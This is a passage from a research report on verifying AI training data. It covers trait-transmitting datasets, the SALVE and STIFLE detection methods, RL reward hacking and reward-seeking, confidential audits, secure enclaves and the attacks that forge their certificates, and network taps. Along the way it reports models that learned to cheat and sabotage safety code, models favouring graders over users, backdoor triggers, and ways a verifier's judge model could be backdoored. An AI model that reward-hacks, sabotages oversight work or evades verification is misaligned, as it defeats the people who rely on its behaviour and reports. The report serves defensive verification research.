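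Hidden effects do not always require a shared base model either. A 2026 technique creates them by selecting from real preference data, which consists of pairs of replies, one better and one worse. A model scores each pair by how well it agrees with a secret instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used a small model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in this way, with instructions to be sycophantic or evil. The chosen pairs had no apparent connection with the instruction, yet training on them strengthened the trait in unrelated models from other developers. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found more generally that a dataset that passes safety screening can still misalign a model trained on it.

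### Finding a hidden trait without knowing what it is

Two methods from 2026 let a verifier look for such traits without guessing them first. Hu, Koyejo and Potts reason that if a prompt gave the teacher its trait, that prompt should make the teacher's data easier to predict than any other would. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt. It first replaces the system prompt with a block of numbers and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words, building up the answer a sentence at a time and keeping the versions that best predict the data.

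SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists generated by teacher models with a preference for one of four animals, and 18 of the prompts named the right animal. An earlier method of the same type got 17 right, and seven methods of other types got none right. SALVE also worked on the selected preference data. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could identify the trait. Random preference data almost always produced bland prompts.

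Researchers have so far tried the method only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait. A single prompt can describe only the strongest effects of a dataset, so a verifier could miss a weak but dangerous trait if the dataset also has a stronger, harmless one. The recovered prompts also contain invented details, which a verifier could mistake for findings. For example, one prompt that described a sycophantic assistant also included complaints about carbohydrates.

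Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each one and record how the weights change. Skills such as summarising news or solving mathematics problems change the weights by different amounts in different datasets, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them in much the same way each time. The method, called STIFLE, therefore looks for the most consistent change:

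û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S reduces the parts that vary and leaves the part that stays the same. When the researchers exaggerated that part enough to see what it does, models began to mention the hidden animal in reply to questions such as "What is the capital of France?". Removing that part suppressed the preference for the animal and left the models about as good at their tasks.

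STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences with one 7-billion-parameter model, using nine datasets at a time. A verifier would need several datasets known to come from the same teacher, which requires records of which model wrote which data. The method would probably miss a backdoor, because a trait that appears only after a trigger need not affect everything the teacher writes.

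### Behaviour that comes from scoring rules

All of these methods trace behaviour to a document or an example. In reinforcement learning, the source can instead be the scoring rule. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened another reward that had limited flattery, a cause that a search of the corpus for flattering text would not have found.

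Training against a score can also change a model's goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. The versions increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

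It may be impossible to trace a misaligned behaviour to any one training task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, a more varied set of tasks favours strategies that succeed on all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards. If so, the mixture could teach the model to pursue high scores for their own sake even if every task in it is sound.

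The instructions a model receives during training also affect what it learns from misbehaving, as they did with the insecure code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The model became misaligned in other ways too, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour.

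Ranking the model's attempts by influence has not worked well so far. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find a planted cause. The experiment rewarded a small model for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", but only on some of its attempts and only early in training. All the standard methods found the responsible attempts at more than four times the rate of chance. However, a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by how much they changed the weights also did well, and on two of three runs it matched or beat the best standard method. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned a lot, but could not identify which attempts within those steps were responsible.

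Retraining gave much clearer results. In an earlier, very similar set-up, removing the specially rewarded attempts reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random attempts made no difference. But one retraining run would not be enough, because results varied even with identical settings. The planted behaviour appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test replies in the three runs of the main experiment.

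### What developers would have to disclose instead

The California and EU forms do not ask for scoring rules. To trace a behaviour that came from reinforcement learning, a verifier would need the scoring program and the full task, including the system prompt and any tools the model could use. If a learned judge gave the scores, the verifier would need that judge and its training data instead of a scoring program. If the developer combined several rewards, the verifier would also need to know each one's weight and when the weights changed, since such a change was the problem with GPT-4o.

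Outsiders also need the model's attempts, with their scores and in their original order, because a scoring rule does damage only if the model discovers how to exploit it. The developer would have to keep the text itself, since Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes and the study of individual attempts had to use newly generated ones instead. Storage need not be a serious obstacle, as ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up roughly 400 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the size of the K2-Horizon pretraining data.

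With checkpoints from before, during and after the run, the verifier could see when the behaviour appeared and restart training from just before that point without a suspected task or reward. To help outsiders decide where to look first, a developer could also report which tasks it had found the model cheating on, how often the model cheated, and whether the developer had corrected the scores or discarded the attempts.

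Few developers are likely to publish all of this. Good tasks are expensive to build, and rivals could copy them. A public scoring program could also end up in the next model's pretraining data, and the model could learn from it how to cheat. Developers would therefore have to share much of this evidence confidentially with a verifier.

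## Inspecting data that cannot be published

When a developer will not publish its training data, a verifier may still be able to examine it in private. In a confidential audit, the two sides agree on a claim and how to test it, and the developer fixes the dataset with a commitment. The verifier's tests then run where the data is stored, the developer controls what information leaves, and the verifier publishes a verdict. Outsiders have to trust the verifier about anything they cannot see, so they need to know the audit's terms as well as its result.

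### Agreeing on the terms

Suppose a developer claims that its training data contains no instructions for making nerve agents. Before the search, the developer and the verifier should write down what counts as instructions, which datasets the claim covers, which tests the verifier will run and what result would refute the claim. Otherwise, the developer can argue that whatever the verifier found was not the kind of document it meant.

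They also have to decide whether to include post-training data. It is much smaller than pretraining data, so it takes less work to search, but developers may guard its tasks and scoring rules more closely. If the developer leaves it out, the omission should be stated in the verdict, since fine-tuning can teach a model what a filter kept out of pretraining.

Choosing a verifier to inspect the data is difficult. A verifier whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to please the developer. A regulator or court could choose instead, but the developer may not want to show its secrets to someone it doesn't trust. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that a third party whom both sides accept is difficult to find, and that such audits are often too expensive to be practical. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021)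 adds that audits can build trust only if the auditors have strong incentives to report accurately and a failed audit has real consequences.

A developer that controls access can also limit which questions outsiders investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions the two sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A developer could impose the same limits on an audit of training data, although this investigation was not one.

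### Running the tests

The developer should publish its commitment before it learns the details of the tests. Otherwise, it could delete the data they would detect before committing to the dataset. If it commits to a separate hash for each document, the verifier can also check that any document they see belongs to the dataset. The commitment doesn't show that the model was trained on this data, so the verifier also needs the transcript checks described earlier.

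A verifier might be allowed to read the documents, or only to run programs that search them. A verifier who reads the documents can notice problems nobody thought to search for and see why a search produced false matches. Running programs exposes less of the data, but the verifier has to know in advance what to look for. As a compromise, programs could search all the data and the verifier could read a limited number of documents in a secure room.

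The verifier also has to decide whether to sample at random, search suspicious sources, or do both. A random sample gives an estimate of how common a kind of document is, but will probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus. A targeted search is more likely to find them, but its results don't generalize well to the rest of the data. The verifier should draw any random sample only after the commitment, so that the developer cannot prepare for it.

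Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a document if the verifier asks enough questions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 16 well-chosen questions can identify one word, so about 16,000 would reveal a document of 1,000 words. Developers therefore have good reason to limit the number of queries and inspect each program before running it.

But a developer who inspects the program learns what the verifier is looking for. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluations must protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods protect them poorly, especially the evaluator's. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons to protect the evaluator's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who has seen a test can prepare a model to pass it. The commitment stops the developer from changing the dataset under audit, but not from tailoring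 the next one to the test.

A useful verdict gives the claim, the commitment, the training stages covered, the tests and the share of known examples that the tests caught. It should also list any tests the developer refused to run and say whether the developer removed anything from the report. Otherwise, readers may take "nothing found" as a clean result even if the developer blocked the test most likely to find something.

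### A remote search by EleutherAI and OpenMined

Outside studies of private AI systems typically require long legal agreements, access to a secure site or tight limits on the questions researchers can ask, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). Searching the data remotely could make these studies easier to repeat. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing data its users cannot see, describes a trial of this with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*.

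EleutherAI kept the dataset on its own machines. The outside evaluator received mock data with the same structure but invented contents. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it through OpenMined's software, PySyft. EleutherAI could ask for changes or approve the program to run on the real data, and it inspected the results before releasing them.

The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The researchers chose these as fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens. Most of the dataset's more than 200,000 documents were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a non-public collection with a lot of material about these agents. The program looked for documents that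 used a search term often, giving more weight to terms that were rare in the rest of the dataset.

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents, but the evaluator received only a summary. This showed that the dataset contained such material, but the evaluator could not judge how dangerous it was or work out why the search had gone wrong without reading the documents. A closer look showed that many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release small samples to let the evaluator improve the search.

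The search for influenza missed 43% of the relevant documents, so the results would not have supported a claim that something was absent from the data. The researchers could calculate this figure only because they already knew which documents were relevant. A verifier in a real audit would not know that, so the researchers advise evaluators to measure how well a test works before sending it. The code is public in OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024).

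The trial also left the first of the three questions open, because the evaluator could not be sure that EleutherAI had run the agreed program on the promised data. A dishonest developer could run it on a cleaned copy of the data. The researchers list this as a problem for future work. Harack proposes preventing it with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The developer's hardware would produce commitments during the original work, and the developer would later bring the data to the centre. Programs there would check the data against the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

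### The Anthropic demonstration

In 2024 OpenMined also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. The project, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), did not inspect anyone's training data. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential test material.

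The model and the dataset were both already public, though Harack describes this as running code on "private data from multiple organizations". Trask and colleagues left large-scale tests to future work, but Harack argues that the approach could be applied at scale today. Harack also suggests that developers could use this technology to show that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge. An enclave can show that a search program ran as agreed, but it doesn't make the search more accurate, so a program that misses 43% of the relevant documents would still miss them.

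The demonstration showed how much time people spend agreeing on a test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but the computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. At that rate, 1,000 separate queries would take almost 12 weeks of full-time work, so a serious audit would need approval for many queries at once.

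OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test with material that was actually confidential. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. They could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. Again, nobody examined the training data. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations involving sensitive data and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

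### Inspection under court order

Copyright lawsuits have forced OpenAI to open its training data to outsiders. In 2024 it agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman and other authors inspect the data, the first time it had allowed this, according to Futurism. The representatives would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a federal magistrate judge adopted these terms. According to TechStory, they also had to sign non-disclosure agreements and leave their phones outside. They could take notes on a computer in the room but not copy training data into them, and OpenAI supervised the transfer of the notes at the end of each day.

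The New York Times and other publishers have had a much longer dispute with OpenAI over access to its training data. In February 2024, the Times asked for evidence about the use of its articles. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no efficient way to search the data for them. The court ordered an arrangement for the publishers' lawyers and experts to search the data themselves, in a single room in San Francisco.

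In News Plaintiffs (2026), a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the publishers report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They accuse OpenAI of refusing to install some of their software and of shutting down searches in progress. In November 2024 OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the publishers had to redo weeks of work.

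OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* disputes this. OpenAI says a change the Times had requested to the machine wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, where the Times should not have been storing its searches. It also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

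The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI had already searched its datasets for their articles while telling the court that it lacked the tools. They say this came out only in April 2026, when the court made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. Much of the testimony is redacted, so outsiders cannot easily judge the claim. OpenAI denies obstructing the publishers and has accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). In November 2026 the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

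These publishers had advantages that most safety verifiers would lack. They had their own articles to search for, they were trying to show that material was present, and they could ask a judge to intervene. The work still took them years. In a voluntary audit, the verifier should settle in advance which software the developer will install and who will back up the results. The verifier should also ask for a list of relevant searches the developer has already run.

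Developers can also make the results useless by hiding too much of them. In the same litigation, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. These were users' conversations rather than training data, but the publishers report that the court called the sample "unusable". Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order that let OpenAI keep even the size of one dataset confidential. If a safety verdict omitted this figure, readers could not calculate the number of bad documents from their rate.

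### Testing the data or testing the model

Auditors may not need the training data if they can test the finished model. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, argues that training data alone cannot show whether an AI system meets a given standard. For example, the same data could produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that does not, depending on how the developer used it. An auditor with access to the finished system can test for discrimination directly by sending it inputs and studying its answers. Cen and colleagues think such testing is often more than enough, though they see some value in training data as evidence of how carefully a developer works.

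Their argument is convincing for claims about what a model does, but weaker for claims about the data itself, such as that it contained no test questions, because testing the model cannot settle those claims.

Training data can also help a verifier decide how to test the model. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor can choose better tests after learning how much data the developer used and whether it included computer exploits or examples meant to make the model safer. If a search turns up a large collection of exploit code, the verifier can test the model's hacking ability more thoroughly. If hundreds of otherwise unrelated documents contain the same odd phrase, the verifier can put the phrase in a prompt to see whether it triggers a backdoor.

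Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send text to the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed.

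Goyal and colleagues measured how far auditors can make up for poor access to a model with more queries or more computation. In measuring how differently small models treated two groups of people, extra queries and computation helped more than access to the models' internal calculations. But when a developer might have replaced a model's real answer with its answer to another input, access to those calculations was decisive. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could bargain on this basis. They did not include training data in the comparison, but their method could be extended to other kinds of evidence.

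### Letting an AI system read the data

An AI system could read training data and report only its conclusions. It could cover far more of a corpus than people can, and judge meaning better than a keyword search. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a similar approach for models, in which rival countries have an AI system they both trust evaluate their models. In principle, this system could check complex properties and reveal only the results, but they caution that this depends on favourable developments in AI.

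A complete reading would be expensive, but a large developer could afford it. At 10 cents per million tokens, reading K2-Horizon's 22 trillion pretraining tokens once would cost $2.2 million.

Both sides would have to trust the system's judgement. Language models have disagreed with human checkers about Poison Fountain's errors, which is a reason for caution. The verifier can measure the system's accuracy by planting known examples, as described earlier for filters.

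The verifier would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the system. A developer who trained it could build in a backdoor that makes it approve any document containing a trigger, then add that trigger to the data. An open model from a third party would be safer, but a developer who knew which model would read the data could still look for wording that fools it. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on several suitable models and pick one at random after the developer has committed to the data. They would also have to test whether instructions hidden in ordinary web pages can mislead the system.

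The developer's main worry would be leaks. If the system explained its verdict in writing, it could quote secret documents or hint at their contents. A one-word verdict such as "pass" reveals very little, but the verifier cannot check the reasoning behind it. One solution would be to publish the verdict and let a human verifier, bound by a confidentiality agreement, read the flagged documents and a sample of the others. The verifier would still need evidence that the agreed system had read the committed data and produced the published verdict.

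### What audit laws cover

A law can require an audit of an AI system without giving the auditor access to its training data. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits compare how a tool scores or selects people from different groups, which can be done without the training data.

The EU's AI Act gives national authorities access to the training datasets of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, when they need it for their work. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information and evaluate the model itself. It does not specifically mention searching these models' training data, so the Commission would probably have to rely on its general power to demand information to do that.

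Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors have to check that a developer follows its own safety framework, they would need to examine training data only where the framework makes a promise about it, such as to filter out weapons-related text. They could then ask for evidence that the filter ran and worked. But a developer could avoid that scrutiny by promising nothing about its data.

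## Signed records of where data came from and how it was used

Provenance attestation uses a chain of signed statements to record where a dataset came from and who changed it. A verifier can find out what a dataset contains by searching it, but usually can't learn this history that way. Ideally the chain runs from the original source to the finished model. Each statement contains a hash of the material it describes and a hash of the previous statement, so nobody can alter one statement without invalidating the ones after it.

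| Link | Who might sign it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Author, publisher or camera | The content may be false or harmful |
| Licence or collection record | Rights holder, or whoever ran the web crawler | The licensor may not own the rights; a stranger may have edited the page |
| Processing step | The team or machine that ran the program | The filter may work badly |
| Training job | Developer, cloud company or processor | The developer may have trained the model further afterwards |
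| Finished model | Developer | The developer may have deployed a different model |

A valid signature shows who vouched for a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the statement is true. If a supplier signs a statement that people wrote all the text in a dataset when a chatbot wrote half of it, the signature will still be valid. But it identifies the supplier, so the verifier knows whom to question and perhaps sue.

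A chain can also be accurate but incomplete, so at least one link has to cover everything the training job read.

### Organisations that vouch for their data

The simplest records are signed statements from the people and companies that handle the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the best-known standard for such statements, C2PA, which comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA manifest records who made a file, when, how and from which earlier files. If those files have manifests too, a verifier can trace the history back through them. A manifest can also record whether the creator allows AI training on the file.

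Some cameras now sign photographs as they take them, and image generators such as Adobe Firefly mark their output as synthetic. But even cropping a photograph invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version. The verifier then has to trust that software, and an attacker who compromised it could forge signatures on any image.

Most web text has no signed record, and the unsigned records that come with datasets are often poor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used corpora. Signing a record does not correct errors in it, such as a wrong licence label.

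### Records borrowed from the software industry

Software companies have a similar problem because they build products from many components that other people wrote. A bill of materials lists the components. Other tools record how a company built a program from them and check that the right people carried out the right steps in the right order.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies these methods to AI models. Its system runs a small program alongside each stage, such as data cleaning or training. The program hashes everything that enters and leaves the stage, records what happened during it, and signs the result. It also copies the hash of each input's record into the output's record, linking the records in a chain. The records go into a log that accepts additions but not deletions. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the small language model BERT, the system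 added less than 8% to training time.

If researchers discover that a dataset was poisoned, they can search the log of signed records for every model trained on it. But the system relies on the log's operator being trustworthy, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect some model vendors to run their own logs. A verifier using one of those logs would have to trust the company being examined.

Outsiders can check much ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its listed components and comparing the result with the released version, but AI records lack this check. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that retraining a model is expensive and may give different weights even with the same code and data. They conclude that a trusted system or third party has to certify each step as it happens.

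Aguirre and Millet's demonstration used a security chip found on most server motherboards. The chip records hashes of the machine's software as it starts up, then ties the training code, the data and the final weights together in a signed bill of materials. The demonstration worked only for fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it. They write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also admit that it does not detect poisoned data. The claim about backdoors is too strong, because the chip can show that nobody swapped the dataset but not that the dataset was clean.

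### A hardware-attested fine-tuning run

Secure enclaves go further, because they also protect the training program while it runs. Newer ones can protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and connect it securely to a GPU. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in this way to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The run produces a certificate as follows:

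1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software before starting it. The GPU signs a description of its own configuration, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
2. Whoever requests the run sends a challenge, such as a new random number, so that nobody can later pass off an old certificate as a new one.
3. The virtual machine loads the dataset into protected memory and hashes it. It also hashes the starting model and the training settings.
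4. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
5. The processor puts all these hashes and the challenge into a report, and adds a code that outside software cannot forge.
6. A separate Intel enclave checks the code and signs the report, which is now the certificate.

The verifier checks the signature, then compares the software and GPU details with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. The dataset's hash is useful only to someone who knows which dataset it belongs to, so an auditor who has inspected the data in confidence can publish the hash of what they inspected. If the two hashes match, the model was trained on the data the auditor inspected.

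Larger datasets don't fit in protected memory. If the data stays on an ordinary disk, the developer could change it after the machine has hashed it, so the machine has to hash each record at the moment of use. Training usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore multiply the hashes together:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)  (modulo a large prime)

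Here d₁ to dₙ are the records, and h turns each record and its position in the dataset into a large number. Multiplying these numbers in any order gives the same product. Because h uses the position, the product changes if someone supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 5.

This check covers every record the program reads, so a single undeclared document would change the hash. Random replay, by contrast, would probably miss 250 poisoned documents packed into one training step.

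| Task | Time without certificate | Time with certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data in memory | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes |
| Preparing 1% of a corpus of books, data on disk | 3.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The certificate slows training only a little, because training already needs a lot of computation for each record. Data preparation needs very little, so the certificate slows it much more. That is unfortunate because Balan and colleagues identify data processing as a stage that current systems don't make fully verifiable. However, a developer can reuse a prepared dataset and its certificate many times. Both columns include the slowdown from the enclave itself, because the runs without a certificate also took place inside one.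 Spoczynski and colleagues cite separate tests in which the enclave's slowdown was below 10% for models like Llama 2.

Scale is a bigger obstacle than speed. These experiments used one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. A frontier developer would need thousands of processors to produce certificates that are consistent with one another.

A certificate also covers only one run, so the starting model needs its own. The verifier has to confirm that the deployed weights have the certified hash. Someone has to read the training program too, because a hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it does what the developer says it does.

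### Breaking the enclave

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware. Cloud customers can often accept this assumption, but here the party being checked may own the hardware.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from Intel machines with all current security updates by observing the traffic between processor and memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. A developer with a stolen key could sign a certificate for any dataset. By presenting another computer's credentials, the team also passed NVIDIA's check while running programs without protection. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

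*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed another physical attack that can forge certificates on the Intel technology that the fine-tuning run used. The attack uses a small device that takes minutes to install.

Other attacks need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one from April 2026 that lets a malicious cloud company forge reports from AMD's enclaves, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another. AMD can fix flaws of this kind. It listed a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August and planned to send server makers a further update in December, according to The Hacker News (2026). A verifier should therefore reject certificates from machines that lack the latest fixes.

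Enclaves can also fail to protect a developer's secret training data. A developer might send the data to an auditor's enclave after checking that the enclave runs the approved search program. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can silently redirect such a connection to a compromised machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this.

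An engineer's forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, argues that certificates lack a statement of who physically controls the machine. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's operator to sign such a statement, but had not released the tools when the post appeared. A signed statement would help if the developer rents computers from a cloud company with good guards and no stake in the result. If the developer owns the data centre, it would be vouching for itself, so the verifier would need a neutral site or inspectors in the building.

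Even so, forging a certificate is harder than writing a false sentence in a training data summary, because it takes deliberate fraud, probably by several employees, any of whom could expose it. Enclaves provide good evidence against mistakes and outside tampering, and they offer better protection than the scrambled code that shields the recording program in *Training Witnesses*. But a verifier who suspects the developer itself of fraud should not rely on them alone.

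### Recording the traffic of a whole data centre

Enclaves certify the training runs that a developer chooses to report. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for unreported runs with network taps, devices that would copy the signal on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

The taps hash all the content that passes through them and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer has to store the content. Months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the original data. The developer sends that data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and reports whether it is what the developer declared. If the developer had brought in an undisclosed dataset, it would have to produce that dataset or fail the challenge.

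The verifier and the developer do not need to trust each other's equipment. A simple glass splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the taps send out, so the developer can confirm that the taps are not leaking its secrets.

Like replay, random challenges are good at detecting large lies. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreports one record in a thousand. If it misreports one in a million, the same formula gives a chance of about 0.3%.

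The proposal has limits when applied to training data. It is mainly meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building, and it does not restrict what can be hidden in incoming traffic, such as users' requests. Taps at the boundary would also miss data that was already inside when they were installed, and synthetic text that the developer generates and uses there.

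Taps on the internal storage network would be more informative than taps at the data centre's boundary, because they could show which datasets the computers read for training. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that internal taps would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, and boundary taps less than 0.01%. Internal traffic is so heavy that the taps would probably have to sample it.

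None of this was ready for use in 2026. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades, but Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built their device. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate it. They estimate that, in the worst case, about 40 megabits per second of hidden data could still leave a large data centre in its models' replies, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

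*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds substantial challenges wherever network taps are placed. Another working paper, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds that training is harder to monitor than ordinary use of a model, because the monitored area may have to include the entire cluster. All these plans also need guards to stop people from carrying data in or out by hand.

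They are intended for a treaty between rival governments, neither of which would trust an enclave that the other side's companies might have designed. A regulator checking one company could probably start with enclaves, since these already exist.

### What signed records add to each claim

Signed records are most valuable for synthetic data, because a model can pass on a trait through text that looks harmless, as in subliminal learning. A verifier tracing a misaligned behaviour therefore needs to know which model wrote the data. The system that certified the fine-tuning run can also certify a model's replies, using hashes of the model, the request and the reply. A data supplier could use it to prove which model generated a dataset, and the verifier could then test that model for the trait, though Chantasantitam and colleagues did not propose the system for this purpose.

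Hashing should add little time to large batches. It took about 27 seconds in the shortest test with the Llama model and 28 seconds in a test with 50 questions, so nearly all of that time was spent hashing the model itself, which the machine needs to do only once. Certificates would also provide the authorship records that the STIFLE method depends on, but they cannot identify the author of AI-written text that a developer has collected from the web.

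The date is the most useful part of a record for checking contamination, because a dataset completed before researchers wrote the test questions cannot contain them. If an independent log dates the data for every stage of training, the verifier no longer has to trust the developer about those dates. For older tests, a certificate can show that a program for removing test questions ran on the whole corpus, but the program may have missed every reworded question.

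An enclave could also certify that a developer ran a particular filter for dangerous knowledge at a particular threshold and trained the model on what was left. This would stop the developer from announcing a strict filter and using a lax one, without requiring it to publish the removed documents. The verifier would still have to measure what the filter missed.

Signed records are weakest as evidence that nobody poisoned the data. Employees or contractors could insert documents between collection and training, and the records can show that they didn't. But much pretraining text comes from web pages that strangers can edit, and the crawler's operator can sign only that a page contained certain words on a certain day. If those words were poisoned, every signature can be valid and the model will still have been trained on them.

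## Proving facts about training data without showing it

The methods described so far for checking secret data all require trusting someone or something, such as an auditor who reads the documents, a company that signs a record, or a chip that certifies which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The developer keeps the data secret and publishes a file that anyone can use to check that a stated fact about the data is true. This already works for small computations, but for AI training the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. At any scale, the fact must be one that a computer can test.

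### Committing to a corpus with a Merkle tree

Suppose a developer has a corpus of eight documents and wants to prove that they all pass a filter for weapons-related text. The filter is a keyword rule, like the first stage of the filter O'Brien and colleagues built. A document passes if it contains fewer than two terms from a published list.

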